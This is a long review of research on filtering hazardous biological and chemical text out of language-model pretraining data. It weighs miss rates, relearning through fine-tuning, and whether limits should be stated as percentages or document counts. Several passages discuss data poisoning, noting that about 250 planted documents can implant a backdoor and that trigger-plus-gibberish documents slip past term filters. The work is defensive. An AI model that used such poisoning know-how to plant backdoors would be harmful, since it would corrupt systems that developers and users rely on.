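Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. Filtering reduced accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. A summary of the paper gives the accuracies as 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. If guessing scores 25%, accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which matches the reported third. The remaining two thirds could come from hazardous documents the classifier missed or from harmless science, and comparing filtered with unfiltered training can't separate the two.

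### A known share of missed text

With an artificial corpus, researchers know the true label of every document and can set the filter's miss rate. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the subject to remove, let a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories past the filter, and measured each model's loss on Spanish text, which is higher when the model knows less Spanish.

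In a 64-million-parameter model, the protection from filtering dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few Spanish stories. But the corpus held 718 million Spanish tokens and 466 million English ones, so a miss rate of 1% left about 7 million Spanish tokens, or 1.5% of the remaining text. Hazardous text is much rarer in a web corpus, so the same miss rate would leave a far smaller fraction. Spanish stories also all teach much of the same vocabulary and grammar. Papers on unrelated laboratory methods have less in common, so protection against learning any one method may fall more slowly.

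The count and the fraction of Spanish stories rose together with the miss rate, so the result fits either hypothesis.

Shilov and colleagues mainly tested an alternative to filtering that they call selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of the network for Spanish (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 units in each layer's feed-forward part). Stories labelled as Spanish could change only these reserved parameters. Spanish stories that the labelling missed could change any parameter, but mostly changed the reserved ones, because the model already used those for Spanish. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed most of the model's Spanish.

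To measure how much Spanish still reached the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve of Spanish loss against Spanish tokens. They then measured the loss of a model trained with masking, and used the curve to find how many Spanish tokens would give an ordinary model the same loss:

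leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in masked training

When 20% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, for example, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was about 0.7%.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which shows that larger models were better at keeping Spanish in the part of the network that the researchers later deleted. The trend is not evidence that filtering works better in larger models, because a filtered model has no reserved parameters and learns from missed text as an ordinary model does, so its leakage by this definition is always 1.

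Shilov and colleagues expect the opposite trend for filtering. They cite the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found, and infer that larger models will need more accurate classifiers. This follows if the count determines what a model learns, because a fixed miss rate lets through more documents as the corpus grows. Their own experiments don't test this inference. Measuring leakage requires a curve of Spanish loss for each model size. Because they enlarged the corpus in step with the model, it would be hard to use these curves to separate the effect of model size from any dilution of a fixed amount of Spanish in a larger corpus.

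They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. One filter deleted only the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. A stricter filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and the resulting model was worse at biology than the first. The first model had evidently learned some biology from articles on neighbouring subjects, even though no articles labelled as biology remained in its training data.

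### Short passages in harmless documents

A model can learn a subject from short passages in documents about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned basic French from training on English web pages, a few of which quoted a sentence or two of French.

Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. They compared two ways to remove medical content, deleting whole documents and replacing only the medical tokens with a placeholder. In models with 521 million parameters, they varied the share of tokens each filter removed, from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

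They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. For the largest model, the factor was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. Under compute-optimal training, computation grows with the square of model size, so the document-filtered model had about the same medical loss as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model had about the same loss as one with 21 million. That is well below the size of the smallest model they trained, so the figure of 7,000 seems to be an extrapolation. Token filtering also hides common medical words in everyday sentences, which could raise the loss without removing much specialised knowledge.

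Among the largest models, the token-filtered model correctly answered consumer health questions about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering had a weaker effect.

These results show that the number of surviving documents is a poor measure of what a filter missed. Suppose a corpus contains a billion harmless documents of 1,000 tokens each, and one in 10,000 includes a hazardous passage of 50 tokens. If a filter removes every document that is mainly about the hazardous subject, the usual count of remaining hazardous documents is zero. But the corpus still contains 100,000 hazardous passages, with as many tokens as 5,000 full documents. The passages would also be spread over far more training steps than 5,000 documents would, so the model may learn more from them. O'Brien and colleagues' term filter is likely to miss such passages because it sends a document on for review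 only if the document contains at least two listed terms.

Both of Rathi and Radford's filters became more effective as the models grew, with an unfiltered model needing a smaller and smaller share of the filtered model's computation to match it. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that the amount learned depends only on the number of medical tokens left in the data. The corpus grew in proportion to the model, so a filter that missed a constant fraction of medical tokens left more of them in larger corpora. If only their number mattered, the share of computation would have stayed constant, but it fell. Model size also changed, and larger models may use medical text differently, so the result doesn't establish that dilution was the cause.

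### A small amount of text after training

Very little text, if added after pretraining, can restore some of what a model lost to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical 20% of a corpus, trained models of four sizes on the rest at the compute-optimal ratio, and fine-tuned them on biomedical papers from PubMed. They counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The table gives this count as a share of pretraining tokens, calculated at 20 tokens per parameter.

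| Model parameters | Pretraining tokens | PubMed tokens needed | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 130,000 | 0.006% |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 120,000 | 0.003% |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 120,000 | 0.001% |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 100,000 | 0.0005% |

The number of tokens needed hardly changed as pretraining grew ninefold. Souly and colleagues similarly found that late checkpoints are as easy to poison as early ones. A hundred thousand tokens is about 80 average web documents, so a developer might conclude that 80 surviving documents would undo the filtering.

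That conclusion would be wrong, because surviving documents are scattered through pretraining. In a dataset of 20.6 billion tokens, 100,000 tokens of medical text would make up about one token in 200,000. The model would spend nearly all its steps on other text, which erodes what it learns from each medical document. In fine-tuning, every batch is on the target subject, and no unrelated training comes between batches or afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that restored the loss fastest, as an attacker would.

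The order of training matters even when the amount of text is the same. Rosati and colleagues moved a fixed block of examples to different points in the training of a 160-million-parameter model and found that the model tended to relearn the task faster when the block had come later. Documents that survive filtering in the last phase of pretraining are therefore a particular concern. In the corpus of O'Brien and colleagues, the filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed about twice the percentage of documents in the final phase that it did in the main phase, so relevant text was probably more common in the final phase.

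Reaching the unfiltered model's loss also doesn't mean regaining all its medical knowledge. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, which mostly differ in style from PubMed papers. The first papers in fine-tuning can lower the loss just by teaching the model how such papers are written. This may explain why Shilov and colleagues found relearning so much slower. After the narrower filter, their model needed 85 million tokens of biology text to regain the unfiltered loss, but the test articles came from Wikipedia, which their unfiltered model had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts and also found relearning slow.

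Glarou and Jaggi developed a way to make this relearning harder. Every 50 steps during pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens instead of 100,000. The extra steps don't use documents that the classifier missed, so the method counteracts those documents only if its effect generalises from the ones the classifier found. Glarou and Jaggi did not test this by varying the classifier's accuracy.

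### No study varies count and corpus size separately

No published study of hazardous knowledge has varied the number of hazardous documents left after filtering and the size of the corpus independently. The filtering studies whose designs are known changed at most one of the two, or changed the corpus and the model together.

| Study | Subject removed | Largest model | Miss rate | Corpus size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
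| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to threats | 6.9 billion | Varied through filter strictness, not measured | Fixed |
| Shilov and colleagues, stories | Spanish | 64 million | Set directly | Grew with the model |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Varied through the threshold | Grew with the model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Not varied | Grew with the model |

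In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, require more extensive filtering. They also note that filtering seems to have failed in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, but that such results are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they filtered.

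A published audit may not reveal the filter's miss rate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audited only documents that its classifier had already scored as harmful. The audit could show that many of these were harmless, but not how many harmful documents had scored too low. Estimating that number would require checking a large random sample of the documents that the filter kept, because hazardous ones are rare among them.

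Nobody has run the full comparison, likely in part because it would take so much computing time. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 hours of Nvidia H100 time, or five days on 128 chips, for one training run of 550 billion tokens. Training the same model on every combination of three numbers of surviving documents and three corpus sizes (500 billion, one trillion and two trillion tokens) would take about 300,000 hours. A study using a smaller model and a harmless subject such as medicine would need far less computing time, but it would provide weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge in large models.

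### What a model can work out from harmless text

Even a perfect filter would leave a model with some ability in the removed subject. Similarly, the image model of Friedrich and colleagues still produced unsafe pictures after training on data that contained none. A model could work out the outline of a method from harmless text, but not arbitrary details such as exact quantities.

Rosati and colleagues state the point formally. They treat the harmless documents and the hazardous ones, D_H, as independent random samples, and call the trained model's parameters Θ. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the filter removes every hazardous document, then

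I(D_H; Θ) = 0

The parameters then contain no information about which hazardous documents the filter removed. But the model may still be able to perform the hazardous task, because it can learn the required skills from harmless text. In practice the two kinds of text aren't independent. Papers on dangerous pathogens share methods, references and authors with ordinary microbiology, so harmless papers may provide some information about what the removed ones contained.

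Models can also combine facts that no single document states together. Casper and colleagues cite several studies of this ability and consider it an open question whether unsafe capabilities could emerge in practice from text that has passed a filter.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did no better than guessing when they could not compare the options, which suggests that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can infer few specific facts about biological threats. The higher multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret because general biology, test-taking tricks or both may have helped the models rule out wrong options. Two of the filtered models scored 49% and 57% on the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Larger models can probably infer more, as the 32-billion-parameter model in *How2Everything* did with everyday procedures.

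A model's ability in a filtered subject thus has two parts:

ability = what harmless text teaches + what surviving hazardous text adds

A leakage tolerance limits only what a model learns from the hazardous documents the filter misses, not what it would learn even with a perfect filter. A developer could separate the two by training models at several miss rates and extrapolating to a miss rate of zero. Shilov and colleagues could filter the bilingual stories perfectly and measure the result at zero directly, but no one can label real hazardous text that accurately.

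To remove more of the hazardous text, a developer has to remove harmless text as well, and the model loses useful knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues deleted only biology articles from Wikipedia, an unfiltered model needed 7% less computation to match the filtered one on medicine, chemistry and the environment. When they also deleted articles on those subjects, it needed 67% less. Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using hazardous information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

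## What the evidence means for a tolerance written as a percentage

Stricter filtering has drawbacks, so a developer has to decide how much hazardous text to leave in. A limit of 0.001% of training tokens, which may look strict, allows thousands of hazardous documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### From a percentage to a number of documents

The table assumes 1,680 tokens per document, the average length of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, and one hazardous document per million tokens before filtering. The last column uses a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens, the amount on which Reflection AI pretrained its first open-weight model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

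| | 1 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 23.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens allowed at 0.001% | 10 million | 150 million | 238 million |
| Documents allowed at 0.001% | 5,950 | 89,000 | 142,000 |
| 250 documents as a share of tokens | 0.000042% | 0.0000028% | 0.0000018% |
| Hazardous documents before filtering | 1 million | 15 million | 23.8 million |
| Recall needed to reach 0.001% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
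| Recall needed to leave 250 documents | 99.975% | 99.9983% | 99.9989% |

The term list of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of about 98% on labelled papers. At that recall, it would leave 20,000 hazardous documents in the trillion-token corpus, 80 times the number that implanted a backdoor. Those documents would make up 0.0034% of the tokens, more than three times the tolerance.

The number of documents allowed also depends on their length. If they averaged 200 tokens, like the poisoned documents in the agent experiments, a tolerance of 0.001% would allow 50,000 of them in a trillion tokens.

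The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of one simple backdoor, and it is not a safe limit for hazardous knowledge. A harder behaviour needed far more documents. A larger model might also learn a clearly explained method from far fewer than 250. Nobody has tested how many papers on a laboratory method a model needs before it can describe the method correctly.

### Planted and naturally occurring documents

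An attacker chooses how many documents to plant and need not plant more as the corpus grows. If the corpus is ten times larger, the same 250 documents make up a tenth of their former share and use up a tenth as much of a percentage tolerance, but they may still implant the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that a larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant documents.

A filter for hazardous text may not detect planted documents. A trigger phrase followed by a page of gibberish contains no terms from pathogen research, so O'Brien and colleagues' term list would not flag it. The recall figures in the table apply only to the kind of document the filter is designed to detect. Planted documents need their own tolerance and detection methods.

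The number of naturally occurring hazardous documents usually grows in proportion to the corpus, because large web crawls have much the same mix of subjects. If the filter's recall stays the same, so does the fraction of hazardous documents left after filtering, and a developer can make the corpus many times larger without exceeding a percentage tolerance.

The number of hazardous documents doesn't always grow in proportion to the corpus. A limited number of papers cover any given laboratory method, and once a corpus contains them all, further growth adds mostly other text. Adding computer code dilutes hazardous biology further. Synthetic data could have the opposite effect. OpenAI writes in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it uses models to generate extra data in fields where specialised data is scarce. If a developer's model rewrote a hazardous paper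 that the filter had missed, one surviving document would become several.

### The same leak in a corpus ten times larger

The next table shows what four models of learning predict when a corpus grows tenfold. It gives the ratio of surviving documents on one piece of hazardous knowledge to the amount a model needs to learn it, with the ratio in the original corpus set to 1. For the gradual curve, the table instead gives the change in recall, at 10 points per tenfold increase in documents. The range covers both readings of the curve, by count and by fraction.

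| Model of learning | Same documents, same model | Ten times the documents, same model | Same documents, model ten times larger | Ten times the documents, model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant count | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Constant fraction | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Threshold frequency that falls with model size | 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 to 1.9 | 14 to 19 |
| Gradual curve | −10 to 0 points | 0 to +10 points | −10 to 0 points, plus the gain from model size | 0 to +10 points, plus the gain from model size |

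If the training corpus grows tenfold, a developer who keeps the same percentage tolerance allows ten times as many hazardous documents. For a model of the same size, the fraction and threshold hypotheses predict that this is as safe as before, while the count hypothesis predicts ten times the effective dose.

If the model also grows tenfold, the threshold hypothesis supports the opposite conclusion, because larger models can learn rarer facts. Under that hypothesis, the old percentage becomes 14 to 19 times too lenient. Under the count hypothesis, it becomes ten times too lenient, or more if larger models need fewer documents. Although they propose different mechanisms, both hypotheses therefore support lowering the percentage at least as fast as the corpus grows, while only the fraction hypothesis supports leaving it unchanged.

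The choice between number and fraction can matter more than the gradual curve suggests. The two readings of that curve differ by only 10 points for a tenfold change, but success on a procedure with several steps can change by far more.

If a model needs both a minimum number of exposures and a minimum frequency to learn a fact, keeping the documents on that fact below either minimum would prevent learning. But both minimums can fall as models get larger, so neither a count nor a percentage is meaningful until the developer specifies a model size.

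### Why removing 90% doesn't erase a fact

On the curve for BLOOM-176B, a fact with 10,000 relevant documents had a recall of about 55%. A filter that removed 90% of them would lower recall to about 45%. Removing 99% would lower it to about 35%, and removing 99.9%, which leaves ten documents, would lower it to about 25%. Each tenfold reduction in the number of documents lowers recall by about 10 points.

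Even if some correct answers at low document counts are lucky guesses, a filter with high recall can leave enough documents for a model to learn a widely documented fact. The same filter might remove every document about an obscure method.

How the surviving documents are distributed across methods matters as much as their total. If all 5,950 documents allowed in a trillion tokens described one method, recall would be above 50% on BLOOM's curve. If they were split evenly among 1,000 methods, each would have about six documents, which is below the range the curve reliably covers.

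The biography experiments, scaled up to a 7-billion-parameter model, suggest that the model learns a fact only if it appears at least 70 to 100 times per trillion tokens. If each of the same 5,950 documents stated a different method once, the model could learn none of them. If the documents instead repeated each method just often enough to reach the threshold, it could learn 60 to 85. This threshold is extrapolated a long way from small models, but with any threshold, a percentage would leave unclear how many methods the model could learn.

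### Exposures can exceed the document count

Repeating the best sources and giving scientific text more weight late in training both increase exposures:

exposures = documents in each phase × passes in that phase, added over all phases

In a training run like that of O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous text might make up 0.001% of the 500-billion-token main phase and 0.01% of the 50-billion-token final phase. Each phase would contain 5 million hazardous tokens, or about 3,000 documents. If the final phase reused the documents from the main phase, the developer would count 3,000 documents, but the model would have 6,000 exposures. Hazardous text would make up 0.0018% of the tokens over the whole run, but half the exposures would come in the last eleventh of training.

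The model may also learn more from those late exposures. It has less time to forget them, and O'Brien and colleagues note that developers raise the learning rate again at the start of this phase. Developers also tend to choose specialised material for it. Reflection AI used "STEM and other niche knowledge" in the first of two such stages for Beam. A developer should therefore set a separate, stricter tolerance for the final phase instead of averaging that phase with the main one.

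### What developers publish

In reports from 2025 and 2026, developers describe their filters much more often than they state what the filters left in the data. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI writes that it trained on "trillions of tokens" and reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI also reduced several biology datasets by about half, which would lower recall by only 3 points on BLOOM's curve. For GPT-5, OpenAI reports that it used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service that detects harmful content.

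Other developers give similar descriptions. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions "safety filtering" in line with Google's commitment to responsible AI. In its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its filtering methods. When O'Brien and colleagues released their filter in 2025, they wrote in a blog post that no model provider had described its filtering methods.

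An outsider often can't convert a percentage into a count because the developer doesn't disclose the size of the corpus. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose the highest size category on the European Union's form, "More than 10 trillion tokens". A tolerance of 0.001% would allow at least 59,500 documents in such a corpus, and a reader couldn't calculate the maximum. AIAL, an Irish research group that grades these summaries, marked down Google's summary for Gemma 4 because it gave only high-level information where the form asks for detail.

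Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which assesses what Google discloses about its models, says the company does not reveal the size of its training data. Google also withholds details of its datasets because, it says, they could help someone poison the data. That concern is reasonable if a small, fixed number of documents is enough for an attack, but it doesn't explain why a developer couldn't publish a tolerance or a measured miss rate.

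Researchers usually report a filter threshold as a classifier score or as the share of data removed. Chen and colleagues reported results for a score of 0.939, while Glarou and Jaggi, and Rathi and Radford, set their filters by the share of tokens removed. Neither figure shows how much hazardous text remained. A filter that removes 20% of a corpus could catch all the hazardous text, or it could miss much of it if the classifier scored the wrong documents highly.

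Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on synthetic ones. The classifier that they chose had an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 of 0.94 is consistent with any recall from 89% (if precision is perfect) to 100% (if precision is 89%), so the classifier could have missed anywhere from none to 11% of the hazardous test documents. At those rates, it would leave between zero and about 110,000 of a million hazardous documents in the training data.

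Friedrich and colleagues are unusual in reporting how many unsafe images remained after filtering. Their filter removed 96,000 images and kept 7.85 million, which they then checked with three other classifiers. A majority of the three judged 1.0% of the kept images unsafe, or about 78,000, almost as many as the filter had removed. All three agreed on only 0.1%, or about 8,000. A tolerance needs to specify who or what decides that a document is hazardous, because that choice alone can change the measured percentage tenfold.

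A draft of China's national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, forbids developers to collect data from any source in which more than 5% of the information is illegal or "unhealthy". The website Tech Jack Solutions reports that the final 2025 version keeps the 5% limit and also requires pass rates of at least 96% in manual checks and 98% in technical ones. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the final version, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

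A 5% limit is 5,000 times higher than 0.001%. In a source of one billion tokens, it would allow 50 million tokens of hazardous text, or about 30,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. This limit may work against a general tendency to produce objectionable text, but it would do little to keep a model from learning a specific weapon-making method.

### Five ways to state a tolerance

A developer could state a tolerance in several forms. The limits in this table are examples of wording, and no experiments support treating them as safe.

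| Form | Example | What the developer has to measure | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of corpus | 0.001% of tokens | Hazardous tokens left and corpus size | The number of documents on each fact |
| Miss rate | 1% of hazardous documents | Recall on documents like those in the corpus | The number of hazardous documents before filtering |
| Documents per fact | 10 on any one method | Surviving documents, grouped by method | Repetition and model size |
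| Exposures for a named model size | 20 on any one method, for 7 billion parameters | Surviving documents by method and passes in each phase | The effect of related harmless text |
| Results from test models | No measurable gain on hazardous questions from a known leak | Performance after several training runs | The behaviour of larger models |

A miss rate is useful for comparing filters, but a developer can infer little about risk from it without knowing how much hazardous text the data contained before filtering. The effect of the text a filter misses also depends on the rest of training. Rathi and Radford report that filtering can still work with noisy labels if the developer uses enough compute for pretraining.

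### The case for percentages

A percentage tolerance suits general tendencies, such as how often an image generator produces violent images. The most relevant percentage is probably the hazardous share of material on similar subjects, rather than of the whole corpus.

A percentage is also easy to compare between corpora, and a large one is easy to audit. If a random sample of *n* documents contains no hazardous ones, an auditor can be about 95% confident that the hazardous share of documents is below 3/*n*. To support a limit of 5%, the auditor needs to check only 60 documents and find no hazardous ones.

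Audits get much harder at the levels relevant to rare knowledge. A limit of 0.001% requires a clean sample of 300,000 documents. If documents averaged 1,680 tokens, a trillion-token corpus would hold about 595 million of them, and showing that no more than 250 were hazardous would take a clean sample of about seven million. Reviewers' mistakes also become a serious problem, because a reviewer who wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would flag about 300 in a sample of 300,000, hiding the few hazardous ones.

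An auditor could save work by sampling more heavily from documents that scored just below the filter's threshold. But the sample would still have to include low-scoring documents, in case the classifier had scored some hazardous ones far too low.

### The case for counts, and the difficulty of counting

Counts suit triggers and rare facts better than percentages do, because a handful of relevant documents can matter however much unrelated text surrounds them. Counts also make the size of a leak clearer. A developer who reads that 89,000 hazardous documents may remain is more likely to ask what they contain than one who reads that 0.001% of tokens may be hazardous.

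The main objection to writing the tolerance as a number of documents is also an objection to a percentage, because both depend on a count of hazardous documents that is hard to make. The documents that survive a filter are the ones it failed to detect, experts disagree about what is hazardous, and a short hazardous passage in an otherwise harmless article may not count as a hazardous document. If a developer underestimates the number of surviving documents by a factor of ten, the percentage will also be too low by a factor of ten.

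Counting documents separately for each fact is harder than estimating a total. The developer has to decide which documents describe the same method, including translations and papers that use different names for it. Experts would also have to list the dangerous methods in advance. That list, with the number of surviving papers on each method, could help someone looking for dangerous methods. A developer might need to give the detailed counts to a trusted auditor and publish only whether each count was below the limit.

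Specific counts seem manageable for a short, known list of especially dangerous methods, but probably not for all hazardous biology. The developer would therefore also need a percentage or a miss rate as a general limit.

### Testing with a known leak

A developer could avoid some of the counting problem by training test models. The developer could invent laboratory methods with arbitrary quantities that no model could guess, write 10 documents about some methods and 30, 100 or 300 about others, and add them to the corpus after filtering. Testing the trained model on each method would measure how many documents it needs to learn one. Repeating the experiment with a larger corpus would show whether that number grows.

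Adding similar invented documents before filtering would also let the developer estimate the filter's miss rate directly from the share that survives. The estimate would apply only to real hazardous documents that resemble the invented ones in style and vocabulary, so the developer would need to invent forum posts and lecture notes as well as papers.

Such tests can reveal failures that don't show up in classifier scores. The classifier with the highest F1 score in Chen and colleagues' experiments, 0.96, needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. This two-step filter slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which they had compared the classifiers. Casper and colleagues warn that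 a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filtering didn't work, and then have to start again, so a test that takes less compute is worth running first.

The developer should test the models after post-training as well as before. Friedrich and colleagues found that fine-tuning their image generators on only safe images increased the rate of unsafe outputs in every condition. They suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable in general. A similar improvement could help a language model express hazardous knowledge that it had stored but could not use before.

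The hardest step is applying results from small test models to a large one. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model learns only the methods that appear at least 1,000 times in a trillion tokens. Under the capacity theory, a 7-billion-parameter model could learn methods that appear 80 to 110 times, so a tolerance based on the smaller model would be about ten times too lenient. Under the interference theory, the figure would be nearer 380. The developer would have to train test models of several sizes to find out which estimate is closer, and the final model would probably still be larger than any of them.
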